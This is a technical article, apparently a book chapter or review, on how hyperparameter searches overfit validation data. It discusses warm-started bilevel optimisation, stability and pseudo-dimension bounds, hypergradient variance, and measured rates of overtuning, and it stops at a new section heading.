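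Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, describe a mechanism that would explain this. A large network can usually fit a small training set equally well with many different sets of weights, and which set it ends up with depends on where training starts. If training restarts from the same point each time (a cold start), the final weights depend on the current hyperparameters and not on earlier ones. If training continues from the current weights (a warm start), the weights move only as far as the new hyperparameters require, so earlier hyperparameters can still affect them.

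They illustrate the effect by training a classifier on just two artificial points, one for each label, with the positions of the points as the hyperparameter. The real data lie on either side of a wavy line. With a cold start, training on two fixed points can't produce a wavy boundary. With a warm start, the points move while the classifier trains, and its boundary can end up fitting the real data, even though it trains on only two points at a time.

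Vicol and colleagues conclude that warm-started weights can encode a surprising amount about the validation objective even when there are few hyperparameters, so counting hyperparameters may lead us to underestimate how easily a search can overfit. The final strengths also don't fully describe the model, because training a new network from scratch with them may produce quite different weights.

### Related findings from 2025 and 2026

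*On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in problems where the outer search minimises over some variables while maximising over others. When its experiments used too many outer steps or too many inner training steps, validation error kept falling while test error rose. With too few of either, the models underfitted. A slightly larger validation set sped up the search and improved test results. As the curves of Cherian and colleagues had already suggested, a search can overfit by running too long, and the validation score does not show when to stop.

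Most gradient-based tuning methods compute every hypergradient from a single split of the data, so errors caused by the peculiarities of that split accumulate over successive updates. Zhou and colleagues propose an algorithm inspired by cross-validation. It splits the data at random several times, computes a hypergradient for each split, and updates the hyperparameters using the average, so that the errors from individual splits partly cancel. They also developed a version that does the averaging during training to save computation. They report better hypergradients and better results in tuning penalty strengths, finding mislabelled training examples, and learning new tasks from a few examples.

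Another response is to tune fewer settings. *Cross-regularization* (Brito, 2025) trains the weights on the training set and uses gradients on the validation set to tune the amount of random noise added inside the network, which discourages memorisation. The method allows a separate noise level for every unit, which Brito notes would be the most flexible choice, but the experiments use one per layer as a compromise between flexibility and the amount of data needed to set the levels. A network with dozens of layers then has dozens of noise levels to tune instead of many thousands.

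### Large searches that improved the test score

Tuning many hyperparameters doesn't always lead to poor test results. Besides the experiment with ten sequences, Lorraine and colleagues trained an LSTM on the full Penn Treebank. They first tuned seven regularisation hyperparameters, mostly dropout rates, which are the probabilities of randomly switching off parts of the network during training. They then gave each unit or weight its own dropout rate, for a total of 1,691,951 hyperparameters. They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A perplexity of 66 is equivalent to choosing uniformly among 66 words, so lower is better.

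| Hyperparameters tuned | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.72 | 71.91 |
| 7 | 69.22 | 66.40 |
| 1,691,951 | 68.18 | 66.14 |

The largest search has the best test score, but going from 7 hyperparameters to 1.7 million lowered validation perplexity by 1.04 and test perplexity by only 0.26, so about a quarter of the gain carried over to new text. Going from no tuning to 7 hyperparameters lowered validation perplexity by 6.50 and test perplexity by 5.51, so about 85 percent carried over. The extra dropout rates seem to have fitted the validation text to some degree. The 0.26 improvement in test perplexity is less than half a percent, and the researchers give no margin of error for it, so it could also be chance.

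This search did not overfit badly, even though it tuned about 23 dropout rates for every word in the standard Penn Treebank validation split, which has about 73,000 words. The ratio of hyperparameters to validation data therefore does not by itself determine how badly a search overfits. Two differences from the small experiments probably matter. The training set had over 900,000 words, which left the weights much less free to follow the validation set than ten sequences did. The search also started every dropout rate at 0.5 and adjusted the rates gently, with a hyperparameter learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of the value in the image experiments. Lorraine and colleagues did not test which of these made the difference.

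Their network for altering training images, which has 6,659 hyperparameters, was a clearer success. They used it to train a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10. Without tuning, the network left the images unchanged, and the classifier scored 92.5 percent on the validation set and 92.6 percent on the test set. Tuning with three terms of the Neumann series raised these scores to 95.1 and 94.6 percent. The gap between validation and test accuracy grew from roughly zero to half a point, but about three quarters of the validation gain carried over to the test set.

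One reason may be that each of the 6,659 hyperparameters changes how every training image looks, which makes it hard to use them to correct the predicted label of one particular validation image. A decay strength that applies to a single weight is far more specific. So the number of hyperparameters matters less for overfitting than what a search can do with them.

Tuning many optimiser settings has given mixed results. Cherian and colleagues cite Metz and colleagues, who tuned the 20,000 hyperparameters of a learned optimiser and substantially reduced an image classifier's error on new data. Clarke and colleagues compared a single learning rate with a separate one for every weight, tuning both on the validation set. Separate rates gave a slightly lower average test error on a power plant dataset (16.69 against 17.19), but a higher average test loss on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST (0.398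 against 0.369), which has pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 (1.33 against 1.13).

Clarke and colleagues suggest overfitting of the validation set as a possible cause. They also suggest that high learning rates for a few weights may become harmful when the shape of the loss changes during training, but they leave a detailed study to later work. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because both would produce a worse test loss.

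### How to divide the data, and why to retrain

Developers with few hyperparameters often set aside about 10 percent of their data for validation. A larger share provides more data for tuning the hyperparameters but leaves less for training the weights. With more hyperparameters, the validation set should be a larger share of the data.

Clarke and colleagues tested the effect of validation set size on a small dataset about the energy use of buildings. They kept 10 percent of the data as a test set and varied the validation share from 10 percent to 22.5, 33.75 and 45 percent, with 200 random starts for each. Both versions of their method improved at 22.5 percent. Beyond that, the version with single settings got worse, and its median test error was 0.52 at a 45 percent share, compared with 0.30 at 10 percent. The version with one learning rate per weight had a smaller increase between those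 shares, from 0.28 to 0.33, but its results varied more between starts. They conclude only that with many hyperparameters, balancing the competing needs of training and validation takes more care.

These experiments used the weights as they were at the end of tuning. Another option is to keep only the hyperparameters and retrain the weights from scratch on the training and validation data together. The validation examples then help to fit the weights too, so setting aside a large share of the data for validation hurts the final model much less.

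Lorraine and colleagues tested how much retraining helps logistic regression on MNIST. With and without retraining, they varied the validation share and compared a single weight decay strength for the whole model with a separate strength for every weight. For a single strength, the usual 10 percent validation share was about right, and the best test accuracy was similar with and without retraining. Tuning one hyperparameter requires little validation data, so most of the data can still be used to train the weights.

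With separate strengths, the best validation share depended heavily on whether the model was retrained on all the data. The strengths needed a large validation set, and without retraining, only the remaining examples were used to fit the weights. The researchers conclude that a developer who tunes many hyperparameters should use a larger validation share, and that retraining on all the data is then critical for a good test result. This is plausible because MNIST has 60,000 images outside its test set, so a 10 percent share would provide 6,000 images for 7,840 strengths, less than one each. A 50 percent share would provide nearly four each but leave only half of the examples to fit the weights.

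The best strength of a penalty depends on the amount of training data. In a linear problem with random weights and noise, the best single λ is the variance of the noise divided by the product of the number of examples and the average squared weight. The problem with 200 weights and 300 examples had a noise variance of 1 and an average squared weight of 0.01, so the formula gives the strength of 1/3 that worked there. With 600 examples, it gives 1/6. A strength tuned with half the data held back is therefore about twice as large as it should be for retraining on all the data, unless the developer adjusts it.

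In a warm-started search, some of what was learned from the validation set is in the weights rather than the hyperparameters, and retraining discards those weights. This can remove part of the overfitting, much as resetting the weights did for Cherian and colleagues, but it can also remove part of a real improvement. The retrained model may therefore be better or worse than the one the search produced, and the old validation score doesn't apply to it. Because the validation examples are now training data, only the test set can show how good the retrained model is.

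## How much validation data many hyperparameters need

The experiments with different data splits suggest that developers who tune more hyperparameters should set aside more validation examples, but don't establish a general rule for how many. Such a rule would need a measure of how easily a search can overfit its validation set. The number of hyperparameters is an unreliable measure, because tuning four can be enough to overfit, while tuning 1.7 million dropout rates did little harm in the experiment with newspaper text. Theorists have tried other measures, such as the number of configurations a search compares and how much its outcome depends on any single validation example.

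### Choosing from a fixed list

Suppose a developer writes down T configurations before looking at the validation set, trains a model with each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on m validation examples. Suppose also that the loss on any example lies between 0 and s. A theorem in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* then limits how much the winner's validation loss understates its true loss on average:

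expected gap ≤ s × √( ln T / (2m) )

For the error rate, s is 1. With 1,000 configurations and 50 validation examples, the bound is 0.26, or 26 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.019. For the twenty coin-flipping classifiers with 50 validation examples, the bound is 0.17. The best classifier's validation accuracy exceeded its true accuracy by about 0.13 on average, which is within the bound.

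The proof begins with a single configuration. Let X_t be the true loss of configuration t minus its validation loss. The validation loss is an average of m independent terms, so X_t is rarely large. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, makes this precise for any positive number a:

E[ e^(a X_t) ] ≤ e^(a²s² / 8m)

The largest of T positive numbers is never greater than their sum, so the largest of the T gaps satisfies

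E[ max X_t ] ≤ (1/a) × ln( T × e^(a²s² / 8m) ) = (ln T)/a + a s²/(8m)

The right-hand side is smallest when a = √(8m ln T)/s, and that value gives the bound.

Because T appears only inside a logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the number of configurations. With 10,000 validation examples, going from a thousand configurations to a million raises it from 0.019 to 0.026. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every candidate is wrong about half the time. If all 1,000 candidates have a true error rate near 5 percent, a normal approximation puts the gap at about 0.008 or less. The gap shrinks further if the models mostly make the same mistakes.

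The formula also gives a first estimate of the validation data needed per hyperparameter. Suppose that each of d hyperparameters can take k values, and let T count all k^d possible configurations. The bound then covers every configuration the developer could ever pick, so it no longer matters how the search chooses among them. To keep the gap below ε, the developer needs

m = d × ln k / (2ε²)

If every hyperparameter is an on/off switch and ε is 0.05, this comes to 139 validation examples per hyperparameter. The MNIST classifier with 7,840 decay strengths would need 1.09 million validation images, far more than MNIST contains. AlexNet, with 50 million decay strengths, would need about 7 billion.

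### When the validation data shape the configurations

If T counts only the configurations that a search tries, the bound holds only when those configurations were chosen without the validation data. The inequality for X_t requires the validation examples to be independent of configuration t. Gradient-based tuning breaks this condition from the second configuration onward, because each hyperparameter update uses the gradient of the validation loss.

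The formula can then fail badly. In an extreme case, a developer could try one configuration and then use the 50 validation labels to compute a second one that makes the model get all of them right. With T = 2 and m = 50, the formula gives 0.083, but the true gap can be close to 0.9 for a task with ten possible labels. The guarantee would hold if T counted every configuration the search could have reached, but decay strengths vary continuously, so T would be infinite.

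Tuning by hand also breaks the condition, because the developer chooses each new configuration based on earlier scores. Separate theory on the adaptive reuse of a holdout set covers this case. A gradient search gives the developer far more information per step, because it computes a slope for every hyperparameter as well as a score.

### The influence of one validation example

A different approach ignores the number of configurations and measures how much the result would change if one validation example were different. The 2021 paper calls a search β-uniformly stable on validation if replacing any one validation example raises the resulting model's expected loss on any possible example by at most β. The expectation is over randomness in the search, such as the order in which it draws examples. For such a search, the expected gap between true loss and validation loss is at most β.

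The true loss is the expected loss on a new example z, and the validation loss has the same expected value as the loss on the first validation example, z₁. Both examples come from the same source, so swapping them doesn't change any average. After the swap, both terms measure the loss on z₁, but one model was tuned on a validation set that contains z₁ and the other on a set without it. The average gap between the true loss and the validation loss is therefore exactly how much lower the model's loss on an example is, on average, when that example was used in tuning.

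Two extreme cases illustrate β. If a search only sets one number to the average of m validation values between 0 and 1, replacing one value changes that number by at most 1/m. A search that memorises every validation label predicts z₁'s label correctly if z₁ is in the set but may not otherwise, so β can be close to 1 however large the set is.

For gradient tuning, the researchers derived β under the assumption that each outer step uses one randomly drawn validation example. Imagine two searches that make the same random choices on validation sets that differ in a single example. They stay identical until they draw that example, and the chance that this happens within the first t steps is at most t/m. From then on their hyperparameters drift apart, faster if the validation loss curves sharply as the hyperparameters change. The proof also assumes that the outer learning rate shrinks in proportion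 to 1/t. With the largest learning rate that the theorem allows and a loss between 0 and 1, the result simplifies to

expected gap ≤ (1/m) × [ (T^κ − 1)/κ + 1 ]

Here T is the number of outer steps, and κ lies between 0 and 1. κ rises towards 1 as the learning rate or the curvature increases. The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear and can matter only through the slope and curvature of the validation loss.

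The table compares the bounds for a loss between 0 and 1. A bound above 1 is vacuous, meaning it is true but rules nothing out.

| Search | 50 validation examples | 10,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 configurations from a fixed list | 0.26 | 0.019 |
| Any on/off pattern of 7,840 strengths | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 gradient steps, κ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 gradient steps, κ close to 1 | 20 | 0.1 |

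With 10,000 examples and a moderate κ, the stability bound is lower than the bound for a fixed list, because the stability bound shrinks as 1/m and the fixed-list bound only as 1/√m. With 50 examples, the bounds in both stability rows are vacuous. Nobody knows κ for a real network, so a developer can't tell which row applies.

The number of inner training steps, K, matters as well. More steps can make the final weights more sensitive to the hyperparameters. In the general case the bound grows roughly as

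(1 + ηγ)^(2K) / m

where η is the inner learning rate and γ measures how sharply the training loss curves. With ηγ = 0.1 and K = 64, the numerator is about 200,000, so the bound is useless for any ordinary validation set. The researchers constructed a small example in which the sensitivity really does grow exponentially with K, so a better proof could not remove this growth in every case. The bound grows only as K² if the training loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downward. If the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the bound doesn't depend on K at all. Logistic regression with a positive decay strength on every weight is of this last kind.

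The theorem doesn't cover some of the methods in use. It assumes that the weights restart from the same point before every outer step, whereas Lorraine and colleagues carried them over from one step to the next. The researchers who proved the theorem didn't analyse implicit methods such as the Neumann series, although they expect that their definition of stability could handle them. They acknowledge that shrinking the outer learning rate in proportion to 1/t differs from normal practice.

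### Tests on Omniglot and MNIST

The researchers tested these predictions with unrolled differentiation. One experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They picked 100 characters and drew 500 training, 100 validation and 1,000 test images. A linear layer turned the 784 pixels of each image into 256 features, and a small network classified the features. The linear layer's 784 × 256 = 200,704 weights were the hyperparameters, about 2,000 for every validation image.

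The validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose in a long search with 256 inner steps. In a short search with a single inner step, the model underfitted the validation set as well.

The other experiment used 2,000 training, 200 validation and 1,000 test images from MNIST. The researchers gave each training image a wrong label with probability one half, then tuned one hyperparameter per training image, which set that image's weight in the training loss. A good search would reduce the weight of the images with wrong labels. Long searches with many inner steps overfitted here too, with only ten hyperparameters per validation image. When the researchers cut the inner learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1, the search needed 1,024 inner steps to overfit. This fits the formula, in which a smaller η needs a larger K to produce the same gap.

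They ran random search on the same two problems and saw no overfitting, even with many configurations and many inner steps. Random search also reached a clearly higher validation loss than gradient tuning, which they suggest explains its relatively poor test loss. On Omniglot, trying up to 10,000 random configurations hardly lowered the validation loss.

Another theorem in the paper explains why. If the configurations are random points in a d-dimensional cube, the best validation loss among T of them exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

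L × √d / T^(1/d)

where L limits how steeply the loss can change. With 4 hyperparameters and 10,000 draws, this is 0.2 × L. With 200,704 hyperparameters, T^(1/d) is 1.00005, so the guarantee after 10,000 draws is practically the same as after one. Random search probably avoided overfitting on Omniglot largely because it could hardly fit the validation set at all.

The researchers also used the MNIST problem to test the bound for a fixed list directly. With 1,000 random configurations and 64 inner steps, they tried ten validation set sizes between 10 and 1,000 images. The measured gap was roughly proportional to 1/√m, as the formula predicts.

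For gradient tuning, the experiments support the trend the theory predicts more than its numerical predictions. The gap grew with K once K reached 64. But with 100 or 200 validation examples and long searches, the stability bound would be vacuous for many values of κ, so it could not have predicted the size of the gap. Each result is an average over five runs, and the researchers chose learning rates and penalty strengths on a set of images separate from the validation set they were studying.

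### Penalties on the hyperparameters and on the weights

The stability analysis also points to remedies. A search becomes more stable if each validation example has less influence on the hyperparameters, or if the hyperparameters have less influence on the weights. The researchers added one penalty for each purpose:

outer problem: L_val + (μ/2) × (sum of squared hyperparameters)

inner problem: L_train + (ν/2) × (sum of squared weights)

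The outer penalty, with strength μ, pulls the hyperparameters towards zero at every step, so differences between two searches shrink over time, which lowers κ in the bound. The effect of a zero hyperparameter depends on the problem. In the MNIST experiment, it gives a training image a weight of one half, so the penalty favours weighting all images equally. The search moves away from equal weights only if doing so lowers the validation loss enough to offset the penalty.

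The inner penalty is ordinary weight decay with a fixed strength ν. It adds curvature to the training loss, so the trained weights move less when a hyperparameter changes, as in the one-weight formula −w/h. In the bound, it replaces γ with γ − ν. In the example with ηγ = 0.1 and K = 64, setting ν to a tenth of γ reduces the numerator from about 200,000 to 62,000, but the bound is still vacuous.

In the experiments, either penalty alone reduced overfitting in most cases, and stronger penalties worked better up to a point. Too strong an inner penalty could make the optimisation unstable. Neither penalty was better on both tasks, and combining them usually worked slightly worse than using the better one alone. The researchers suggest that once one penalty has solved the problem, adding the other only raises the validation loss. Neither penalty involves comparing the training and validation sets,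 whereas Cherian and colleagues penalise disagreement between the gradients on the two sets.

Each penalty also adds a hyperparameter, μ or ν. The developer can't choose μ by the validation loss, because μ = 0 would usually give the lowest loss. Choosing it requires further data, but since μ is a single number, the bound for a fixed list applies. With ten candidate values and 1,000 further examples, the expected gap in error rate is at most 0.034.

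### Noise in the hypergradient

Stability describes the whole search. Zhou and colleagues instead look at one step of it and ask how far the computed hypergradient is from the one that an average over all possible data sets would give. Write g for the computed hypergradient, ḡ for its average over all draws of the training and validation data, and g₀ for the ideal hypergradient, which uses exact calculations and averages over the same draws. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

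E‖g − g₀‖² = E‖g − ḡ‖² + ‖ḡ − g₀‖²

The first part is the variance and the second is the squared bias. For unrolled differentiation, they prove that

variance ≤ 2M² × [ (1 + L/μ)² / n + 1/m ]

Here n and m are the numbers of training and validation examples, and M is an upper bound on the slope of the loss. L is the largest curvature of the training loss and μ the smallest, so L/μ is large when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. This μ is unrelated to the strength of the outer penalty. The result requires a strongly convex training loss, which rules out ordinary deep networks.

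The bias shrinks exponentially with more inner training steps, but the variance bound does not depend on the number of steps. Better optimisation therefore brings the search closer to the hypergradient of this particular data set, including its peculiarities. Only more data, or a different use of the same data, reduces the variance bound.

It is tempting to use the formula to decide how to divide the data, but it is too loose for that. Take L/μ = 10 and 100 examples in total. The bound for unrolled differentiation is smallest with about 92 training and 8 validation examples. Zhou and colleagues also give a bound for implicit differentiation:

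variance ≤ 12L²M²/(μ²n) + (2M²/m) × (1 + 4L²/μ²)

For the same L/μ, this bound is smallest with about 55 training and 45 validation examples. Both methods approximate the same hypergradient, so the large difference probably comes more from the proofs than from the data. Neither formula contains the number of hyperparameters, even though Lorraine and colleagues found that the best validation share depended on it.

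The remedy proposed by Zhou and colleagues is to average the hypergradient over U random splits of the data. If the hypergradients from different splits were independent, the variance would fall by a factor of U, and this is the bound they state. But every split divides the same data set, so the hypergradients are correlated. If each has variance V and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

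V × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/U ]

For ρ = 0.5 and U = 10, the average has 55 percent of the original variance instead of 10 percent. More splits cannot bring it below 50 percent. Averaging removes the noise from how the developer divided the data, but not the noise from which examples the data set contains.

The method also makes it harder for the search to overfit the validation examples. An example used for validation in one split is used to train the weights in others, and a single list of hyperparameters has to work for all the splits. Settings that exploit the quirks of 50 particular validation images usually won't help when different images take their place. Zhou and colleagues fitted a linear model with five inputs and only two hyperparameters, both penalty strengths, using 100 random seeds, and found that the hypergradients still varied widely from split to split.

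### Counting the patterns that settings can produce

The bound for a fixed list of settings fails when the search adapts to the data, and the stability bound depends on the search method. A guarantee that holds for all settings at once avoids both problems, and pseudo-dimension can provide one even when the settings are continuous.

The loss on each item depends on a single penalty strength α. If we give each item a threshold, every value of α produces a pattern of losses above or below their thresholds. The values of α shatter a set of N items if, for some choice of thresholds, they produce all 2^N patterns. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set they can shatter.

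For example, suppose every loss is U-shaped in α, because both too little and too much penalty do harm. Item A has loss (α − 1)² and item B has loss (α − 2)², each with threshold 1. A's loss is below the threshold when α is between 0 and 2, and B's when α is between 1 and 3. At α = 0.5 only A is below its threshold, at 1.5 both are, at 2.5 only B is, and at 4 neither is. All four patterns occur, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 2. It can't be 3, because three items would need eight patterns, and the six endpoints of their intervals cut the line into at most seven pieces.

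Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2021), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, use a classic result that turns this number into a guarantee. Take N items at random from some source and let H be the range of the losses. With probability 1 − δ, the average loss over the sample differs from the expected loss by at most a constant times

H × √( (pseudo-dimension + ln(1/δ)) / N )

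for every setting simultaneously. Because it covers all settings, the guarantee holds whether a person, a random search or gradient descent did the tuning.

In the recent theory of hyperparameter tuning, each item in the guarantee is a whole task, so the formula gives the number of tasks needed rather than the size of the validation set. Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma (2025) stress in *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* that an item is a data set of images, not a single image. In ridge regression, which is linear regression with one shared decay strength, an item is a full training set together with a full validation set.

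Suppose a company builds a separate sales forecast for each of 200 shops and wants one penalty strength for all of them. Each shop is a task with its own training and validation data, so N is 200. The theory then gives a limit on how much worse the chosen strength will do on average for new shops of the same kind. Someone who tunes a single MNIST classifier has N = 1, so the guarantee is useless no matter how many validation images they have.

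Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma treated only one hyperparameter and assumed that the tuned loss is the training loss itself. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) removed both restrictions. It assumes that the training and validation losses are made of polynomial pieces. For a single task and threshold t, the trained model's validation loss is at least t exactly when, for all weights, either some other weights have a lower training loss or the validation loss is at least t. This condition is a logical statement about polynomials, and results from algebraic geometry limit the number of regions into which such statements can divide the space of hyperparameters. N tasks can produce all 2^N patterns only if there are at least 2^N regions, just as three U-shaped losses would need eight pieces of the line.

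With p hyperparameters and d weights, Le and colleagues' bound on the pseudo-dimension grows as p²d², ignoring logarithmic factors. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, counted the regions more carefully and reduced this to pd². Le and colleagues also show that when an explicit formula gives the trained weights in terms of the hyperparameters, as in ridge regression, the bound is much smaller, growing with p and only logarithmically with the complexity of the formula.

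The table applies these results to a linear regression with 7,840 weights, each with its own weight-decay strength. It omits constants and, in the first two rows, logarithms.

| Result | Grows as | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, general case | p²d² | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nguyen and Nguyen, general case | pd² | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Le and colleagues, explicit formula | p × ln(2d) | 76,000 |

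To bring the gap down to a tenth of the range of the loss, N must be about 100 times the pseudo-dimension. Even the smallest figure in the table therefore requires around 7.6 million tasks, so all three bounds are vacuous for per-weight tuning. With a single shared strength, the explicit formula gives a figure near 10, so about a thousand tasks would be enough. Some companies could realistically have that many, so the theory is useful when one or a few hyperparameters serve many similar tasks.

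Some of this growth is unavoidable. For tuning on the training loss, Le and colleagues constructed examples in which the pseudo-dimension grows at least as fast as p × d, and Nguyen and Nguyen added examples showing how the pseudo-dimension depends on the number of polynomial pieces and boundaries. These are worst cases, and ordinary models may need much less data. The lower bounds also don't cover tuning on a separate validation loss, where nobody has shown that the factor d² is necessary.

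Goyal, Rongali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates*, found a similar dependence for a version of gradient descent that adds random noise to each step. They tuned the learning rate and the penalty together on a set of tasks and got a pseudo-dimension of about d × h for h hyperparameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their analysis accounts for the error from unfinished training, but it requires a convex loss.

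### Why the number of hyperparameters is a poor guide

A few hyperparameters can hold enough information to specify every label in a small validation set. Six hyperparameters stored as 32-bit numbers hold 192 bits, more than the 166 bits needed for the labels of 50 ten-class images, so in principle each possible list of labels could have its own configuration.

In theory, tuning a single hyperparameter can be enough to overfit a validation set of any size. One example is the rule that answers yes when sin(αx) is positive, where α is the hyperparameter. There are lists of inputs x of every length for which some value of α produces each possible sequence of yes-or-no answers. The rule therefore has infinite pseudo-dimension with only one hyperparameter.

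Ordinary hyperparameters can't do this. Increasing a single shared weight decay strength moves the model smoothly from a close fit towards zero weights, and changing the tenth digit of the strength almost never changes a predicted label. A guarantee has to rely on how the hyperparameters affect the predictions, because the number of hyperparameters alone doesn't limit what they can fit.

A small experiment in the 2021 stability paper shows the effect with only four hyperparameters, the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix applied to the inputs. The researchers generated data in which the answer was the sum of two squared inputs plus noise, and used 10 examples for training and 2 for validation. Gradient tuning and random search reached similar validation losses, but gradient tuning overfitted much more severely and had a worse test loss. Both methods tuned the same number of hyperparameters on the same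 validation data, so the difference came from how they searched.

In their Omniglot experiment, by contrast, random search did not overfit even with 200,704 hyperparameters. The 100 validation labels, each from one of 100 possible classes, hold about 664 bits. Choosing the best of 10,000 random configurations conveys only about 13 bits about the validation set, however many numbers each configuration contains. A gradient search on the same problem adjusts all 200,704 hyperparameters at every step in response to the validation images, so it can absorb far more information in a few hundred steps.

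A gradient search can also generalise when no single validation example influences it much. This may be why Lorraine and colleagues saw little overfitting when they tuned 6,659 hyperparameters that altered their training images.

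## Ordinary tuning: inflated scores and worse choices

Most developers tune far fewer hyperparameters than the experiments with per-weight strengths did, perhaps five or ten. They might try ten to a few hundred configurations and keep the one with the best validation score. Overfitting in such a search can inflate the winner's validation score, or it can make the search choose a model that does worse on new data than one it had already tried. An inflated score misleads anyone who relies on it, but the search may still have picked the right model.

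### Validation gap and overtuning

Schneider and colleagues define both quantities by following a search trial by trial. After t trials, the search has a best-so-far configuration, which is the one with the lowest validation error up to that point. Write val_t for its validation error and test_t for its true error on new data. Then

validation gap = test_t − val_t

overtuning = test_t − min(test_1, …, test_t)

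The validation gap, which they call meta-overfitting, compares two error rates for the same configuration. Overtuning compares the true error of the current best-so-far configuration with the true errors of the earlier ones. Overtuning is zero if the current configuration has the lowest true error among them, and it can't be negative.

| Trial | Validation error | True error | Validation gap | Overtuning |
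|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The first two rows are an example from Schneider and colleagues. After the second trial, the validation error is 15 percentage points below the true error, a wider gap than before, but switching was still the right choice because the true error fell. The third row extends their example. The validation error falls by another two points, so the search switches again, but this time the true error rises by three points.

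Overtuning requires validation gaps that differ between configurations by enough to change their order. If every configuration had the same gap, the search would still rank them correctly.

To compare searches on different problems, the researchers divide overtuning by the search's largest true improvement over its first configuration. In the example, that improvement was 0.05, so the relative overtuning is 0.6, which means the search lost 60 percent of its gain. The researchers call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, meaning that the final model is worse than the first one tried.

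A search that overtunes can still be much better than trying a single configuration, which by definition involves no overtuning. Schneider and colleagues compare a developer who tries one configuration and gets a true error of 0.35 with a search of ten configurations that reaches a true error of 0.20 and then ends at 0.22. The search overtunes by 0.02, but its final error is 0.13 lower than the developer's.

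### Earlier work

The idea is much older than the term. Andrew Ng pointed out in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error, because validation error is a noisy estimate. As Schneider and colleagues describe it, Ng's remedy was to pass over the top scorer when there are too many candidates. The method uses the validation data to estimate how many models one can compare before the top scorer's true error starts to rise. If that estimate is 100 and there are 1,000 candidates, it picks about the tenth-best model by validation score. This beat ordinary selection on noisy artificial data but was often too cautious when there was little noise.

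In 2010 Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot argued that any selection criterion computed from a finite sample has both bias and variance, and that high variance leads to models that do well on validation data and badly elsewhere. On artificial data, they showed test performance getting worse while validation performance improved. Their evidence from real data was more limited. They compared two versions of kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between examples. One version had a single setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the other had a separate setting for each input. The more flexible version could do better on validation data and worse on the test set. Tuning one setting per input is similar to tuning one decay strength per weight, but on a smaller scale.

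### How often ordinary searches overtune

Neither of these papers measured how common the problem is. Schneider and colleagues did, by reanalysing seven published collections of tuning results. The collections cover linear models, tree-based methods and neural networks, mostly on tabular data but also on image and text tasks. Each collection records validation and test results for every configuration. The configurations came from random search or from a grid, which the researchers could replay in random order.

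About 60 percent of the searches had no overtuning, and 70 percent had a relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10 percent had severe overtuning. One collection, with small neural networks on four regression problems, had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15 percent did so severely. The pooled percentages therefore depend on how many searches each collection contributed.

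These figures also leave out the 38.5 percent of searches in which no best-so-far configuration improved on the first by more than 0.001 in true performance. The researchers dropped them because relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so the ratio becomes very large when the improvement is close to zero. Some of the omitted searches were harmless because all their configurations performed about equally well. But if the first configuration was truly the best and the search moved away from it, the search ended up worse than it began. The 10 percent figure thus applies only to searches that found a real improvement at some point.

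To find out what makes overtuning more likely, the researchers analyzed one collection of 14,400 random searches, each with 500 configurations, on ten yes-or-no classification problems. They fitted statistical models that estimate the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. The table below gives the estimates for accuracy, in percentage points. The baseline is an elastic net, a linear model with two kinds of penalty, tuned on 500 examples with a single holdout split of 400 for training and 100 for validation. Each other row changes one factor. Test regret is how much worse the chosen configuration is than the best of the 500 the search tried.

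| Change from the baseline | Validation gap | Test regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Small neural network | 4.8 | 2.3 |

More data and more thorough validation reduce both quantities, and flexible models increase them, as one would expect from noise in the validation score. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500, and five times as high for CatBoost as for the elastic net. They rose with the number of configurations tried, but levelled off before the end of the search. These figures are rough averages, because the statistical models assume that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are.

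Overtuning also depends on the performance measure. Searches that selected by log loss, which is computed from the model's predicted probabilities, overtuned slightly more often than searches that selected by accuracy, but when they did, the relative loss was less than half as large. A likely reason is that accuracy on 100 validation examples changes in steps of a full percentage point, so one lucky example can put a worse configuration first. In other collections, two-class problems, which were scored by how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones, had more overtuning than problems with many classes.

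### Bayesian optimisation against random search

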